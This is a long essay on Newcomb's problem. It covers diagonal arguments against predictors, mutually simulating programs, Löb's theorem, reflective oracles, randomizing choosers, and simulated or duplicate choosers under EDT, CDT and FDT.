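The repairs also require a predictor that can recognise an early decision. A weak predictor might go by superficial signs. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the interviewer Daniel Filan recalls a tournament for programs that could read each other's code. Many entries looked for a piece of text that meant "I will cooperate with you". Filan thought this didn't quite make sense, though such tricks could be better than nothing for a program with little time to compute. A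 chooser facing such a predictor could put the text in her program, take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000, but she would beat the predictor only because it was a poor one.

### Is the problem fair?

The paper that introduced functional decision theory answers the two-boxers' complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality by arguing that the prize depends only on what the chooser decides, not on how she reaches the decision. A problem that paid only those who choose by alphabetical order would be unfair, because the prize would depend on the method of choosing.

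*Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, a forum discussion, first questions whether this defence applies to that problem. The predictor can follow only programs below a certain complexity. If two choosers both one-box, one after a short calculation and the other after a very long one, the predictor might fill the box only for the first. The prize would then depend on how they reached the decision.

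Some respondents defend the problem as a simplified form of real bargaining, like the game with the 9 and the 1, and argue that a good theory should handle it whether or not anyone calls it fair. The original questioner answers that being too clever is sometimes a disadvantage in life, and that a theory of rational choice needn't correct this. Another reply describes a long series of such games with a predictor that learns from the earlier ones. The predictor would eventually notice whether the chooser one-boxes, however complicated her program is, and only her policy would then matter.

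The last reply seems right about the series, where the predictor would have a record with this chooser. The complaint still holds for a single game, where the predictor has no such record and a long program that ends in one-boxing may go unrewarded because the predictor couldn't work out what it would do.

### A chooser who does the opposite

Now suppose the chooser and the predictor can compute the same things, and the chooser wants to make the forecast false. Can any predictor be right about her?

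Let P be any predictor in the form of a program. Given a full description of a chooser, it outputs "one" or "two" after a finite time. Define a chooser D as follows:

1. D runs P on D's own description.
2. If P outputs "one", D takes both boxes. If P outputs "two", D takes only the opaque box.

D takes both boxes if P predicts it will take one, and takes one if P predicts it will take both, so P is wrong about D either way. Since P could be any predictor, no predictor is right about every chooser. D can run P on D's own description because a theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that a program can contain its own description. Logicians call this a *diagonal argument*. Alan Turing used one to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

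D always makes the forecast false, but doesn't always profit:

| P's forecast about D | Opaque box | D takes | D's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | full | both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxing | empty | the opaque box | $0 |

D beats the predictor only in the first row, and P determines which row occurs. A predictor that will be wrong about D either way may as well leave the box empty and save the million. D then does worse than the stronger chooser in Slepnev's problem, who got $1,000.

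D's behaviour in the second row is also strange. D works out that the opaque box is empty, then turns down $1,000 to prove the predictor wrong. Someone who wanted only money would take both boxes in that row too. The diagonal argument doesn't apply to her, because she two-boxes whatever she finds and P could easily be right about her.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that real people can be like D. He called a person *contrapredictive* if surprising the predictor matters more to her than which option she gets. In Newcomb's problem she would have to value the surprise at more than $1,000, the amount she gives up by one-boxing when the opaque box is empty. He also assumed that she knows all of the predictor's data and has time to calculate what follows from them. If the data implied that she would pick one option, she would see this and pick another.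 So the data imply either something false or nothing about her choice.

A chooser who predicts the predictor can beat it even if nature contains no randomness. Reversing its first forecast doesn't help the predictor, because she works out its final forecast, however many reversals it makes. A third person watching them both might predict everything, but only if she can't work out his forecast or doesn't care about it. Scriven notes that the number of forecasters she can prove wrong is at most one less than the number of options she has. Since she can only take one box or both, she can't prove two forecasters wrong if they disagree.

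He also drew a conclusion about past accuracy by imagining a mysterious instrument that predicts a person's choices perfectly during a trial period. Nobody knows that it is reliable until the trial ends, so its readings can be used in a rational forecast only afterwards, when they become part of the data. If the person can see the readings, she will then do the opposite. "The instrument, because it works, now must fail," he wrote. Its perfect record is no guide to the next case, because the record gives her a reason to defy the readings.

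Schlesinger (1977), in *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, went much further and denied that any evidence could establish such a predictor's proficiency. The diagonal argument doesn't support this claim. For each predictor, it constructs a chooser whom that predictor gets wrong. It doesn't show that the predictor would be wrong about a hundred ordinary players who can't work out the forecast and don't want to defy it.

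### Can both of them finish?

In their 1960s paper *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Jane Richardson and David Lewis, who later defended two-boxing, found a hidden assumption in Scriven's argument. A failed forecast is interesting only if the predictor had enough time to calculate it properly, but the chooser also needs enough time to duplicate that calculation. Scriven assumed that both could have enough time at once, which Lewis and Richardson called the *Compatibility Premise*.

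Suppose that following another person's calculation to the end always takes a minute longer than the calculation itself. Then the predictor and the chooser can't both have enough time to finish. If the predictor calculates for 60 minutes, the chooser needs 61 to duplicate it, but the predictor needs 62 to follow a 61-minute chooser. If the predictor has 62, the chooser runs out of time before she learns the forecast, and the predictor is right. If it has only 60, it has to guess, and she can duplicate the guess and do the opposite.

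The premise is easy to miss because "both can in principle do enough calculation" is ambiguous. For any chooser there could be a predictor with enough time to predict her, and for any predictor there could be a chooser with enough time to avoid being predicted. It doesn't follow that a predictor and a chooser could both have enough time against each other. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that they could, and thought Scriven's startling conclusion was a good reason to reject the idea.

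They denied that endless calculation is possible even in principle. If it were possible, no predictor that must stop at some point could predict a chooser with no time limit. But the predictor could then be unlimited too, and if two unlimited calculators faced each other, neither would ever stop.

The same holds for D. D runs P as one of its steps, so it takes longer than P, and P can't have reached its forecast by running D to the end. A larger predictor could run D and predict it correctly, but some other chooser would do the opposite of what that predictor forecasts.

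"Equal power" is unclear here because the usual story gives the chooser more time. The predictor has to finish calculating before it fills the box, while she can continue afterwards. If their machines are equally fast and she has a free week after the box is sealed, she can repeat everything the predictor did. To keep its record against equally powerful choosers, a predictor should therefore set an early deadline for their choice.

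### A forecast that the chooser can see

Time no longer matters if the predictor has to reveal its forecast. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone enters a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. An engineer could build the box from ordinary parts, and it would work in a deterministic world. More data or a faster computer won't help a predictor that has to enter its prediction into this box.

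Ismael argues that the box doesn't threaten determinism, because determinism doesn't imply that a perfect predictor could exist *inside* the world. The apparent problem arises if the box is told the prediction of an intelligence like the one Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle, and could therefore calculate the whole future. But the laws fix the future only given the total state of the world, including the fact that there is nothing else in it, and no part of the world can collect all of that information. In relativistic physics, tomorrow's events here also depend on distant events whose influence can't have reached anyone here today.

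The prediction is also one of the causes of the flash, so to predict the light, the predictor would first have to predict its own prediction. An observer who gives the box no prediction does not have this problem, and can easily say what the box will do once someone else has given it one.

In Newcomb's problem, making the opaque box transparent is a way of revealing the forecast. Whether a correct forecast then exists depends on how the chooser responds to what she sees:

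| If she sees a full box | If she sees an empty box | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | One-boxes | One-boxing only |
| Two-boxes | Two-boxes | Two-boxing only |
| One-boxes | Two-boxes | Either |
| Two-boxes | One-boxes | Neither |

The last row is D and the box with the lights. In the row above, the predictor can't be wrong, so it can pick any forecast. If it pays the prizes itself, it will presumably pick the one that saves it a million dollars.

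The table shows that three claims can't all be true: that the predictor is right about every possible chooser, that a chooser can learn the forecast before she chooses, and that some possible chooser would do the opposite of any forecast she learned. The box with the lights makes the third hard to deny. Newcomb's original rules make the second false, so a predictor can be right about everyone. If the chooser is a peer who can calculate the forecast, the second is true, and the predictor can't be right about every possible chooser. It can still be right about her if she belongs in one of the first three rows. The record doesn't show which row she belongs in, because the players in it never learned the forecast.

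### When each simulates the other

Suppose the chooser and the predictor each try to predict the other by running the other's program. The predictor runs the chooser's program, which begins by running the predictor's, which begins by running the chooser's, and so on, so neither reaches an answer. The rules have to specify what goes in the opaque box when the predictor hasn't finished. If the box stays empty, the chooser can get no more than $1,000.

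In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) use the game of Matching Pennies to explain the difficulty. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match and the second if they don't. If each could read the other's program and correctly predict its output, one of them would always have wanted to show the other side. They quote the economist Ken Binmore, who observed that a machine can predict opposing machines perfectly, but not while also playing against them. Giving both players a device that can tell whether any ordinary program will stop doesn't help, because a program that uses the device is no longer ordinary.

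### Simulation that stops at random

A small change ends the regress. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. As *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes it, the program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other player's program and copies its move.

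The idea carries over to two peer predictors in Newcomb's problem. Take ε = 0.01.

- *The predictor* forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.01 without looking at the chooser. Otherwise it runs her program once and forecasts whatever that run does.
- *The chooser* one-boxes with probability 0.01 without looking at the predictor. Otherwise she runs its program once and does whatever that run forecasts.

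The predictor will probably run the chooser, who will probably run another copy of the predictor, and so on. But each program in the chain has a 1 per cent chance of stopping there, so the average chain is 100 programs long. The chance that it is longer than 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. The last program outputs one-boxing, and every program above it copies that answer. The box is therefore certain to be full, and the chooser is certain to one-box and get $1,000,000.

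Other choosers do worse against the same predictor. One who always two-boxes finds a full box only in the 1 per cent of cases where the predictor didn't look at her, so she averages 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000.

A contrarian runs the predictor once and does the opposite of what that run forecasts. Let p be the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. It does so either without looking, or because the contrarian it ran had seen a forecast of two-boxing:

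p = 0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − p)

This gives p = 1/1.99, or about 0.503.

| Chooser's program | Chance of a full box | Predictor's accuracy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the simulated forecast | 1 | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| Does the opposite | 0.503 | 50% | about $503,000 |
| Always two-boxes | 0.01 | 99% | $11,000 |

The contrarian ruins the predictor's accuracy but gets only about half as much as the chooser who goes along with the predictor. Unlike D, she also can't reliably defy the forecast. Her simulation uses fresh random numbers, so it shows her only what the predictor tends to forecast. The diagonal argument fails here because she has no access to the actual forecast about her.

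The method doesn't extend well to more than two players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that if every program simulates each of two others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 0.01, the average is 1.98, and the simulations can multiply without end. Adding a third party like Bostrom's Metapredictor could cause this unless ε were at least one half.

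### Agreement by proof

A program can also find out what another will do by proving it. Suppose the predictor fills the box if it finds a proof that the chooser will one-box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The chooser one-boxes if she finds a proof that the box is full, and otherwise two-boxes. A theorem proved by the logician Martin Löb shows that both searches succeed, even though it seems that each can succeed only after the other has.

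Löb's theorem applies to formal systems, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Let S be the statement "the box is full and the chooser one-boxes".

1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. Then the predictor finds a proof that the chooser one-boxes, and fills the box.
3. The chooser finds a proof that the box is full, and one-boxes.
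4. So S is true.

The system can go through these steps itself, so it proves that if S is provable, S is true. It therefore also proves S, by Löb's theorem. If both players search long enough, they find the proofs, and the chooser gets a million dollars.

However, this chooser takes one box *because* she has proved that the box is full. Arntzenius called people who one-box with transparent boxes insane, and he could fairly say the same of her. If she were disposed to take both boxes on finding the proof, there would be no proof that she one-boxes, so the predictor would leave the box empty and she would get $1,000, as in Slepnev's problem.

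*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* includes a program that is easier to defend. It cooperates if it can prove that if it cooperates, the other player will too. The corresponding chooser one-boxes if she can prove that if she one-boxes, the box is full. This is close to the reason one-boxers usually give. A similar use of Löb's theorem shows that she also gets the million.

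### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues deal with the regress differently. They give every player access to the same *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions like "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", even when M consults the oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

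This freedom is enough to avoid the diagonal argument. Take a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability greater than 0.5, and then does the opposite of the answer. Either fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would never output 1 if the oracle always said yes, and would always output 1 if it always said no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, where a random answer is allowed.

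"Reflective Oracles: A Foundation for Classical Game Theory" describes an oracle that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The paper proves that agents who follow causal decision theory and use such an oracle to compare their options always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it. If the predictor wants only to be right and the chooser wants only money, the only equilibrium is for the predictor to leave the opaque box empty and the chooser to take both boxes. Each then predicts the other perfectly, and the chooser gets $1,000.

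Random stopping, proof and the oracle all end the regress, but they lead to different choices about the boxes. The programs that got $1,000,000, through random stopping or proof, were built to one-box when the forecast was favourable, whereas the oracle's users hold the forecast fixed and compare payoffs. The fact that chooser and predictor can predict each other doesn't settle which way the chooser should reason.

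The oracle also shows what happens to a contrarian. Suppose that she values proving the predictor wrong at s dollars, with s above 1,000. The predictor is willing to randomize only if she is equally likely to one-box or two-box. If q is the chance of a full box, she is willing to randomize only if

q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × s = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000 + q × s

which gives q = ½ × (1 − 1,000/s). If s is $2,000, the box is full a quarter of the time and she leaves with $250,500 on average, not counting the pleasure. If s is $10,000, she averages $450,500. Someone who cares only about money gets $1,000. In this game it pays to have a strong and well-known wish to annoy the predictor.

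No ordinary computer could be a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that a program can approximate some of them, with answers that become correct in the limit. But according to the paper, the assumption that all the players use the same oracle is hard to justify. The assumption matters when there is more than one equilibrium. If the chooser would one-box on seeing a full box and two-box on seeing an empty one, either forecast would be correct, and two peers with different oracles could expect different forecasts.

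### Tossing a coin

A chooser who can't work out the forecast, or can't reliably defy it, can still try to be unpredictable. In *Cheating Omega*, she tosses two quantum coins and takes both boxes only if both land tails. No predictor can foresee how the coins will land, so the best forecast is one-boxing, which has a probability of 0.75. The predictor therefore fills the opaque box, and she averages $1,000,250.

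More generally, let c be the probability that she one-boxes. If c is above one half and the predictor makes the likelier forecast, her expected payoff is

1,000,000 + (1 − c) × 1,000

which approaches $1,000,500 as c falls towards one half. She now beats the predictor almost half the time. A less accurate predictor doesn't change this advantage. Suppose it reverses its forecast 1 per cent of the time. The two coins then bring her $990,250, against $990,000 for simply one-boxing.

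The predictor can reduce her gain by demanding a higher probability of one-boxing before it fills the box:

| Fills the box if c is above | Most she can expect | Its accuracy about her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | just under $1,000,500 | just over 50% |
| 0.75 | just under $1,000,250 | just over 75% |
| 0.95 | just under $1,000,050 | just over 95% |
| 0.9995 | just under $1,000,000.50 | just over 99.95% |

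Nozick's rule is stricter, since the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomize. A chooser with c just above one half then averages about $500, less than she would get by two-boxing. The predictor needs to foresee only that she will use a coin, not how it will land. An ordinary computer's random numbers wouldn't help her even without the rule, because a good enough predictor could reproduce them.

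The predictor doesn't actually need a rule against randomizing. It could run one simulation of her, with fresh random numbers, and forecast whatever the simulation does. The box is then full with probability c, and her expected payoff is

c × 1,000,000 + (1 − c) × 1,000

She now does best by one-boxing with probability 1. The change barely lowers the predictor's accuracy, which falls from 50.1 per cent to just over 50 if c is 0.501.

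Even against a predictor that always makes the likelier forecast, the coin is a poor bet, because she gains at most $500 on average and risks $1,000,000. If there is more than a 1 in 2,000 chance that the predictor will misjudge her device and leave the box empty, she should one-box. The device also has to control what she does. If she would take both boxes even when it selects one, her real probability of one-boxing is zero, and the predictor will predict that she takes both.

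*Cheating Omega* ends with a predictor that has no skill. It tosses a coin to make each forecast and has promised to destroy the universe if the forecast is wrong, so anyone alive to check its record finds it perfect. Among the survivors, those who one-box for certain have $1,000,000 each, while those who use the two quantum coins average $750,250.

Randomizers can also make a skilled predictor look unskilled. Suppose 100 players all use the two coins, and the predictor reads their probabilities perfectly. It forecasts one-boxing for every player, so it is right about the roughly 75 who one-box and wrong about the roughly 25 who two-box. A predictor that always forecasts one-boxing would have the same record. The next chooser has no coins, follows EDT, and concludes from this record that her choice is no evidence about what is in the box. She takes both boxes and gets $1,000, because the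 predictor foresaw her choice.

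## What if the predictor is a copy or a simulation of the chooser?

Suppose a predictor makes every forecast by working out what it would do in the player's place. Suppose also that it would one-box, and that half of all players do. Like the lazy predictor, it forecasts one-boxing for everybody, so its record gives a follower of EDT no reason to one-box. But if the next player is an exact duplicate of the predictor, the duplicate will work through the same problem in the same way, so the forecast can't be wrong.

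A good record can also be weaker evidence than a look at the copy. By Laplace's rule, a thousand correct forecasts in a row support a credence of about 0.999 in the next one. Someone who has checked that two computers hold the same program, start in the same state and receive the same inputs can be more confident than that before the first game. (This assumes that neither has to simulate the other simulating it, which would bring back the regress.)

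### Is the copy faithful?

People are much harder to copy than programs. Neal thinks a predictor could reach an accuracy like 0.9999 only by simulating a player's thoughts and surroundings in detail, because a choice may depend on whether an old memory comes back or a pencil lead breaks. Quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy, since no process can duplicate an unknown quantum state. A coarser copy might be good enough, but *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* treats that as an open scientific question. Neal guesses that, for some people, even a very similar simulation could have a significant chance of choosing differently from the original.

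A record can still test the copying, though some records do so much better than others. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), Leslie imagines sitting opposite a computer model of himself, on a screen that looks like a mirror. He bites his tongue while waving his arms anticlockwise, and he pretends to blow his nose, then shoots his hand towards a button. The replica does the same every time. A few minutes of this would test the copy that matters, in the surroundings where it will choose. Successes with other people would show only that the copying usually works.

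A record also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the predictor makes. Suppose it is right about 980 of 1,000 players. The simulation may be perfect, with a careless assistant filling the box wrongly 2 per cent of the time. The box then has a 98 per cent chance of matching any player's choice. Or the simulation may be perfect for 960 players and no better than a guess for the other 40, whose thoughts depend on tiny accidents, which also makes 980 successes. But a player who knows that she is one of the 40 should treat the forecast as a coin toss, and EDT then favours two-boxing by $1,000.

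Neal (2006) draws this distinction in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He thinks the assistant's mistakes don't undermine the problem, but mistakes that happen whenever a player thinks of a particular argument would. Leslie sees no significant difference between a replica that errs 8 per cent of the time because of its electricity supply and one that errs as often because it is crude. Leslie is right if the chooser can't tell whether the crude parts affect her, but if she can tell, Neal's distinction matters.

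### The Prisoner's Dilemma between duplicates

Lewis argued that a Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In his version, two prisoners in separate rooms are each offered $1,000. If a prisoner declines it, the *other* prisoner gets $1,000,000. Let the prisoners be a chooser and her duplicate, with her payoff first:

| | Duplicate declines | Duplicate takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
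| Chooser declines | $1,000,000; $1,000,000 | $0; $1,001,000 |
| Chooser takes the $1,000 | $1,001,000; $0 | $1,000; $1,000 |

Her own payoffs are exactly those of Newcomb's problem. The only apparent difference is that her million depends on what someone else does, where in Newcomb's problem it depends on a prediction. Lewis removes this difference in steps:

1. In Newcomb's problem, she gets the million if and only if someone predicts that she will decline the $1,000.
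2. Nobody actually has to make a prediction. It is enough that some process takes place whose result *could* support one, and that the million depends on the result.
3. One such process is to watch what a replica of her does.
4. The most readily available replica is another person in the same situation, such as her fellow prisoner.

A stranger is a poor replica, but EDT's threshold of 0.5005 is so low that even a poor replica may meet it. Lewis concluded that people who one-box against a good predictor and people who cooperate with a similar partner hold "one opinion in two guises", and he rejected it in both. He would take the $1,000 no matter how alike the prisoners were or how certain they were of choosing alike, because his choice would not affect his partner's.

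The tickle defence is weak when the choosers are duplicates. In a passage Neal quotes, Ahmed points out that if two prisoners deliberate in the same way, each learns the outcome of that deliberation only by deciding, so her decision is evidence of the other's.

### Limits on Lewis's claim

Jordan Howard Sobel objected in 1985 that not every Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players almost certainly choose alike is a Newcomb problem of the same kind. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, sets out his reasoning. Two prisoners may be nearly certain to match for unrelated reasons. Suppose that the chooser is 99 per cent sure that she will decline the $1,000 and, on separate grounds, 99 per cent sure that her partner will. The probability that they match is

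0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802

But her partner is still 99 per cent likely to decline if she takes the money. Under EDT, declining is worth $990,000 and taking is worth $991,000, so she should take it under both EDT and CDT. A long record of matching choices would look the same whether the two reasoned alike or were both habitual cooperators. To apply the record to a choice that breaks the habit, she has to know why their choices matched.

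Badici accepts the example but denies that it refutes Lewis, whose argument relied on the chooser and partner reasoning similarly rather than on their decisions matching. This reading seems fair, since Lewis allowed that a partner could be too unlike the chooser for the theories to conflict.

José Luis Bermúdez argued that players who know they are reliable replicas of each other no longer face a genuine Prisoner's Dilemma. Badici replies that Lewis never required so much confidence. Exact duplicates do have that confidence, so Bermúdez's objection applies to them if it applies to anyone. But the objection is about whether to call their situation a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each of them still has to decide whether to take the money.

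Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, adds that only some Newcomb problems are Prisoner's Dilemmas. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A predictor that cares only about being right has no such preference, because it does equally well with either correct forecast. Brams and Kilgour's predictor has this preference because it would rather be right about a one-boxer than about a two-boxer.

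Neal objects that an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma contains no *individual* prediction. He describes two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who face Lewis's payoffs. If Sue's choice is some guide to Alice's, it is just as good a guide to Mary's, or to that of anyone else of the same type. So Neal compares the case to his impersonal Newcomb problem, in which everyone gets the same forecast.

He also works out how much Alice's choice should tell her about Sue's. Suppose Alice's opinion about people like herself is the one she would have after watching *n* of them, half of whom cooperated. Her own cooperation then raises her probability that Sue will cooperate from 0.5 to 0.5 + 1/(2n + 2), and defecting lowers it by the same amount. EDT compares the resulting payoffs:

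| Earlier cases Alice has seen | Shift in probability | EDT's advantage for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | about $89,900 |
| 100 | 0.005 | about $8,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | about −$1 |

Here a longer record makes Alice's own choice less informative, because one more case hardly changes her view of the group. After about 1,000 cases, under EDT she should defect. But if Alice knows that Sue is a duplicate who runs exactly the same process on the same inputs, no amount of data about other embezzlers weakens the link between her choice and Sue's.

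### Leslie's double

Leslie agrees with Lewis about replicas but thinks Lewis drew the wrong conclusion. Leslie imagines crossing a plain and reaching what looks like a gigantic mirror, but when he pushes against it he feels flesh. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and a double stands on the other side, doing everything he does. If he throws a stone and kills a bird, his double kills one too.

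Leslie doesn't say that he *causes* the second bird's death, because his double throws the stone that kills it. If he sees a snake creeping up on his double, he is frightened because there must be another snake behind him, and his double runs away out of his own fear. But by deciding to throw, Leslie can make certain that his double throws. He calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it is as good as causing for getting things done, since anyone who wants a bird dead on the far side need only kill one on this side.

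Quasi-causing works in both directions, since the double also ensures what Leslie does. It can also run backwards in time. Suppose Professor Laplace predicts Leslie's choices with a computer replica of Leslie that runs faster than Leslie does. If Leslie one-boxes now, he ensures that the replica one-boxed earlier, and the replica's choice caused, in the ordinary way, the professor to put in the million. Leslie therefore one-boxes and gives up the $1,000.

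Leslie then considers the dominance argument. He replaces the replica with an actor who watches the chooser and tries to copy her. Her movements cause the actor's, but the payoff table is the same as before, so she seems to get more by defecting whatever the actor does. Nobody should accept that argument about the actor, and Leslie thinks it fails for the replica too, because it treats the two choices as disconnected.

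A two-boxer can agree about the actor, because Nozick restricted dominance to states that the choice doesn't influence, and the choice does influence the actor's move. It doesn't influence the replica's move, so the actor example shows why the restriction is necessary but not why it should also exclude states that the chooser ensures without influencing them.

The disagreement is over what "would" means. Leslie says that if he were to throw, his double would throw. The older version of CDT also asks what would happen if the chooser acted differently, so if Leslie's sentence is true in the sense that version intends, CDT itself recommends one-boxing. But causalists usually mean "would" in a sense that holds the past fixed and imagines a small departure from the laws of nature at the moment of choice, on the chooser's side only. In that sense, the double does whatever he was going to do, even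 if the chooser acts differently. Leslie's reading keeps the two acting alike, which means the past can't be held fixed. If the double has copied every gesture for hours, Leslie's reading is the more natural guide to what the chooser will see next, though a causalist will deny that the chooser should be asking about that.

### The chooser may be the simulation

Leslie always knows which side of the mirror he is on, but if a chooser can't tell whether she is the original or the copy, one-boxing may be the right choice even under causal decision theory.

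Aaronson's 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* argues that a reliable predictor has to contain a copy of the chooser. In his example, the chooser remembers Andrew, a counsellor at Camp Kirkville who told him off for hiding candy bars. "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar" have 27 letters in total, which is an odd number, so he takes one box. A predictor that knew nothing about the camp could have got this wrong. If the predictor does contain a copy of the chooser, the chooser can't know that he isn't that copy. Aaronson presents this as a way to take the million without believing that the future affects the past.

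A reader objected that the predictor needs to forecast only one choice, which might involve a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that the choice could depend on any memory the chooser cared to use. This is a good reply for people who choose by counting letters, but most people don't choose that way. The same reader pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, a predictor could check whether a player accepted it instead of running a simulation. The player then could not be a simulation, and the argument for one-boxing would fail.

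Neal gives the calculation for a chooser who knows that the predictor has simulated her. If she is the simulation, her choice determines whether the predictor fills the real box. The table shows what the *real* chooser gets:

| | She is real, simulation one-boxed | She is real, simulation two-boxed | She is simulated, real chooser one-boxes | She is simulated, real chooser two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
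| She one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates. It is better by $1,000 if she is real and worse by $1,000,000 if she is simulated. With an equal chance of being either, CDT gives

U(one-boxing) − U(two-boxing) = 0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

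The predictor's accuracy R doesn't appear in this sum. EDT also recommends one-boxing, by $999,000 × R. When R is close to 1, that is almost twice CDT's margin of $499,500, because EDT also counts what her choice indicates about the other version of her. CDT counts only the effects of one choice, but both versions have to choose, and if both one-box, the real chooser gets 2 × $499,500 more than if both two-box.

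Neal's 2006 paper points out that Nozick's friend, who can see into the box, may not exist in the simulation, and that if he does exist and understands the situation, he will change his advice and recommend one-boxing.

### Why should the simulation care?

The $499,500 depends on the assumption that a simulated chooser wants the real one to get the money. The simulation probably ends soon after it chooses, and it can't spend anything. If it cares only about itself, the last two columns are worth nothing to it whatever it does. The sum becomes 0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $0, or −$500, and CDT recommends two-boxing again. EDT still recommends one-boxing.

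Aaronson assumes that the goal is the real chooser's earnings, even for the simulation. Neal defends this assumption on the grounds that the chooser and the simulation have almost identical thoughts and neither knows which one it is. He doubts that the simulation could coherently be indifferent to the real chooser, because a person changes from minute to minute, and someone who didn't care about a near-identical person would have little reason to care about her own future self. However, people often do treat their own future differently from anyone else's, and decision theory normally takes a chooser's desires as given. Neal's other suggestion avoids this dispute by supposing that the chooser had planned all along to give the money to charity, so both versions want the same thing.

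A little concern is enough. Let w be the value that the simulation puts on a dollar for the real chooser, as a fraction of a dollar for itself. CDT favours one-boxing when

0.5 × w × 1,000,000 > 0.5 × 1,000

that is, when w is above 0.001.

She doesn't have to be sure about the method either. Let k be her credence that the predictor used a conscious simulation, and suppose that if it did, she is equally likely to be either version. Her credence that she is simulated is then k/2. With full concern for the real chooser, CDT favours one-boxing when

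(k/2) × 1,000,000 > (1 − k/2) × 1,000

or when k is above about 0.002. This gives a follower of CDT a reason to look at the record. An accuracy of 0.7 is no sign of simulation, since sorting people into categories can achieve it. An accuracy of 0.9999 about people who try hard to be unpredictable is difficult to explain in any other way, and Neal allows a chooser to infer simulation from it.

A causalist can resist by denying that a simulation would be conscious. She then knows that she is real, and Neal thinks she should treat the forecast like one based on categories and take both boxes. She can also say that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, since the chooser is no longer sure that the predictor has already filled the box. Neal accepts this as one reading. Whether or not the case counts as Newcomb's problem, it doesn't help decide between EDT and CDT, because both recommend one-boxing.

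The argument also requires that the simulated chooser can't tell she is in a simulation. If the simulated room had a telltale flaw, the chooser could one-box when she saw it and two-box when she didn't, and the real chooser would leave with $1,001,000.

The argument also doesn't extend to Lewis's prisoners, because both duplicates are real and each wants money only for herself. The chooser may be unsure which one she is, but taking the $1,000 makes her $1,000 richer either way, so under CDT she should still take it.

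Neal offers a further reason not to treat the chooser and her simulations as a single person who makes one choice. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority. If all four versions one-box with probability p, the chance that at least two of the three simulations one-box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real chooser's expected payoff is 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p). This is highest when p is about 0.99983, where it beats certain one-boxing by eight cents. The gain comes from games in which the real chooser two-boxes and most of her simulations don't.

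### One process, two outputs

Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends one-boxing. It treats the chooser's decision process as a mathematical function that takes a description of a problem and returns a choice. If the predictor evaluates the same function, it must get the same result as the chooser. Under FDT, she therefore picks the output that would lead to the best outcome, taking into account everywhere the function runs. This recommendation doesn't depend on whether the simulation is conscious, what it wants or who the chooser might be.

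Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call this link *subjunctive dependence* and describe it as logical, not causal. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* illustrates it with a calculator. Someone who predicts that the calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42 is right because she and the calculator both follow the rules of addition, not because her prediction causes the result.

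For Lewis's duplicates, if the function outputs "decline", both decline and the chooser gets $1,000,000. If it outputs "take", both take the money and she gets $1,000. The duplicates never choose differently, so she declines, even if she cares only about herself and knows which duplicate she is. Lewis would object that she could have had $1,001,000 if she alone had taken the money. A follower of FDT answers that one function would then have to give two different results for the same input.

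FDT often agrees with EDT, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, describes an earlier theory of this type, which represents a decision as the output of a computation that other processes may share. It recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem but follows CDT in a case much like Susan's, where a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses. The gene doesn't compute anyone's decision. A theory of this type should treat a predictor that only reads a gene in the same way:

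| Case | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish duplicates in Lewis's dilemma | Decline | Take the $1,000 | Decline |
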